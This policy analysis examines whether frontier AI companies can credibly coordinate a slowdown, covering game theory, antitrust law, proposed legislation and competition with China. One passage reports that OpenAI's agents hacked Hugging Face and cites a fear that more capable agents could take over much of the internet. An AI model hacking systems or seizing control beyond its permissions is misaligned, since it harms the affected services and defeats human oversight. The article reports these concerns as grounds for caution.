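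It is hard to tell which game AI companies are playing. Felstead quotes an article co-written by Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each developer believes it is better off defecting regardless of what is best for the group, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, as in the assurance game. Amodei's explanation is that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers he now fears.

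Faster AI progress can make racing alone more attractive, because a small lead can grow if a model can speed up research on its successor. But if uncontrolled progress is also more likely to end in disaster, a joint pause becomes more valuable and a joint race less valuable.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had said in February that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training. Kaplan could consistently hold both views if he thought of the problem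 as an assurance game, in which each company is willing to slow down if it is confident that the others will too. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his researchers had helped shape the statement.

Not all of the signatories wanted AI to advance more slowly than it already was. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signatory, who said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

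In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face over the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

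He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone.

Within nine hours, the leaders of its main American competitors had publicly agreed with him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. A few days later, Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*,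 2026).

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down on their own initiative. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to bend regulation to their advantage. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

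Other critics accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote. The investor Gavin Baker thought him sincere but said the proposals would be good for Amodei's business in the long term. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf expects the company to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

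### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Amodei published his second essay on November 30, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

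That makes it better evidence of commitment than a stop to repair a breach. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't see the original schedule, and a company might have delayed anyway to improve its training methods or wait for computers. The embedded evaluators could settle much of this if Anthropic allowed them to publish what they found.

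Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Other research could continue during the wait. If the company produced such a model every three months, the wait would take up about 15 percent of each cycle. Amodei presents it as a small first step toward a speed limit.

OpenAI had stopped parts of its training twice, once before Amodei's call and once after, and had shelved a model. Altman had also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Ruling out a share sale gives up more than an endorsement does, though a company can also postpone a sale for financial reasons.

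Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements did not commit SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind to any particular step, so a rival deciding whether to pause would learn almost nothing from them about how either company would act.

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". This weakens the offer Anthropic had made by June, because rivals have less reason to expect a company to join a pause that its chief executive considers undesirable. It does not weaken the case for joint pacing. He also wrote in brackets that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

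Read literally, this is a new conditional safety commitment, with no exception for what competitors are doing. It would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders stopped believing they could continue safely. Outsiders can't observe that belief, and leaders who want to continue have a strong incentive to keep it, so the commitment should add very little to anyone's estimate of whether Anthropic would pause.

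### What antitrust law rules out

A company may legally slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together might violate the Sherman Act, the main U.S. law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead argues that a court might treat a joint pause this way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

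Concern for public safety may not be a defense. The Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might view catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically, but the companies could face years of litigation before they found out, and could owe three times the harm in damages if they lost.

The legal risk of a joint pause is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and high if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The commitments, checks and punishments for cheating that make a joint pause more believable are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

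Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they treat the essay and that day's replies as evidence of an unlawful deal that would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and trace the coordination back to the July statement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Whatever its merits, the suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep any offer to stop together vague, and a vague offer is less credible.

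Amodei had asked for the government's help with this problem, writing that officials need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to enable them. The first response was unfriendly. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, who heads one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Speaking for himself, Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies still approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

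Antitrust specialists saw options between a broad exemption and no cooperation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts published in November, most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. These options seem better suited to shared tests and security standards than to an agreed pause.

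### A law that binds every developer

A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a stated threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. Writing in June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

A law can also penalize every company that continues, which gives each company a reason to stop and more reason to expect its rivals to stop. A developer with a poor record benefits most, because its rivals no longer have to rely on its word. But the penalty has to be large. In the version of the game where racing alone has a payoff of 5, a penalty of less than 1 would leave a rival better off continuing even if it were certain that everyone else would pause. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum, would make no practical difference, but a regulator with the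 power to order a company to stop could.

By June 2026 Amodei was calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

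He also wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These positions somewhat weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a company trying to protect itself would normally want one national rule and protection from lawsuits. The speed limit will be harder to write, because a law would have to define how fast AI is improving itself, and even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range.

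### How far competition with China limits a slowdown

An American law would not bind developers in China. As Berkowitz reports, Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would move ahead. The size of that lead therefore limits how much safety work could be done during a joint American slowdown.

Kimi K3's results suggest that the American lead was small or absent for some kinds of work by July 2026. The results cover only some abilities, and the strongest American models may be further ahead in the areas that matter most for security. But if the overall lead is only months, American companies can't get the extra year or two that Amodei wanted by slowing down together unless they also lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down.

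Amodei wants both export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese developers and give American ones more time, and agreements with China. Of the possible agreements he outlined, the easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

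Trying to hold China back and offering to slow down together may work against each other. China has less reason to trust an offer from a country that is trying to hold it back, although a government that is falling behind may be more willing to accept a limit on both sides. A joint slowdown would also require each government to check on the other's developers, even though a training run may be much easier to hide than a missile.

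### Cheap talk or a request to be bound

The September calls may have been cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker even if they are insincere. In the assurance game, a developer that intends to continue gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if it doesn't, so it too gains by persuading the rival that everyone is about to stop. Any developer would therefore have endorsed the idea, including one that planned to race. The companies' records add to the doubt. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause seven months earlier, and most of what Amodei asked for in September depended on other people acting first.

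These companies may instead want outside rules because voluntary promises failed. Economists' usual remedy for time inconsistency is to give the decision to somebody else, and a company that expects to be tempted again might sincerely want that. Anthropic argued in February that a careful developer can't protect the world by pausing alone, and asking for a rule that covers everyone follows from that argument. Mowshowitz objects that the company helped create the pressure it describes. It tries to stay in the lead so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages them to race. Amodei concedes that a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

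Sacks's dare to pause alone can't fully show whether a developer is sincere. In the assurance game, even a sincere developer refuses to pause alone if it expects its rivals to continue, so a refusal reveals little. Small steps are a better test because a sincere developer can take them even if its rivals continue. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's decision to stop more of its training in September than it had to are therefore some evidence of sincerity, though neither would slow the industry much.

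Better evidence will come when Congress considers a specific bill. Nearly every company can support a law that requires what it already does. A company that wants to be bound should also support rules that would hurt its own business, such as one letting a regulator stop its largest training run. It should keep supporting them in private meetings with legislators and after it has taken the lead.
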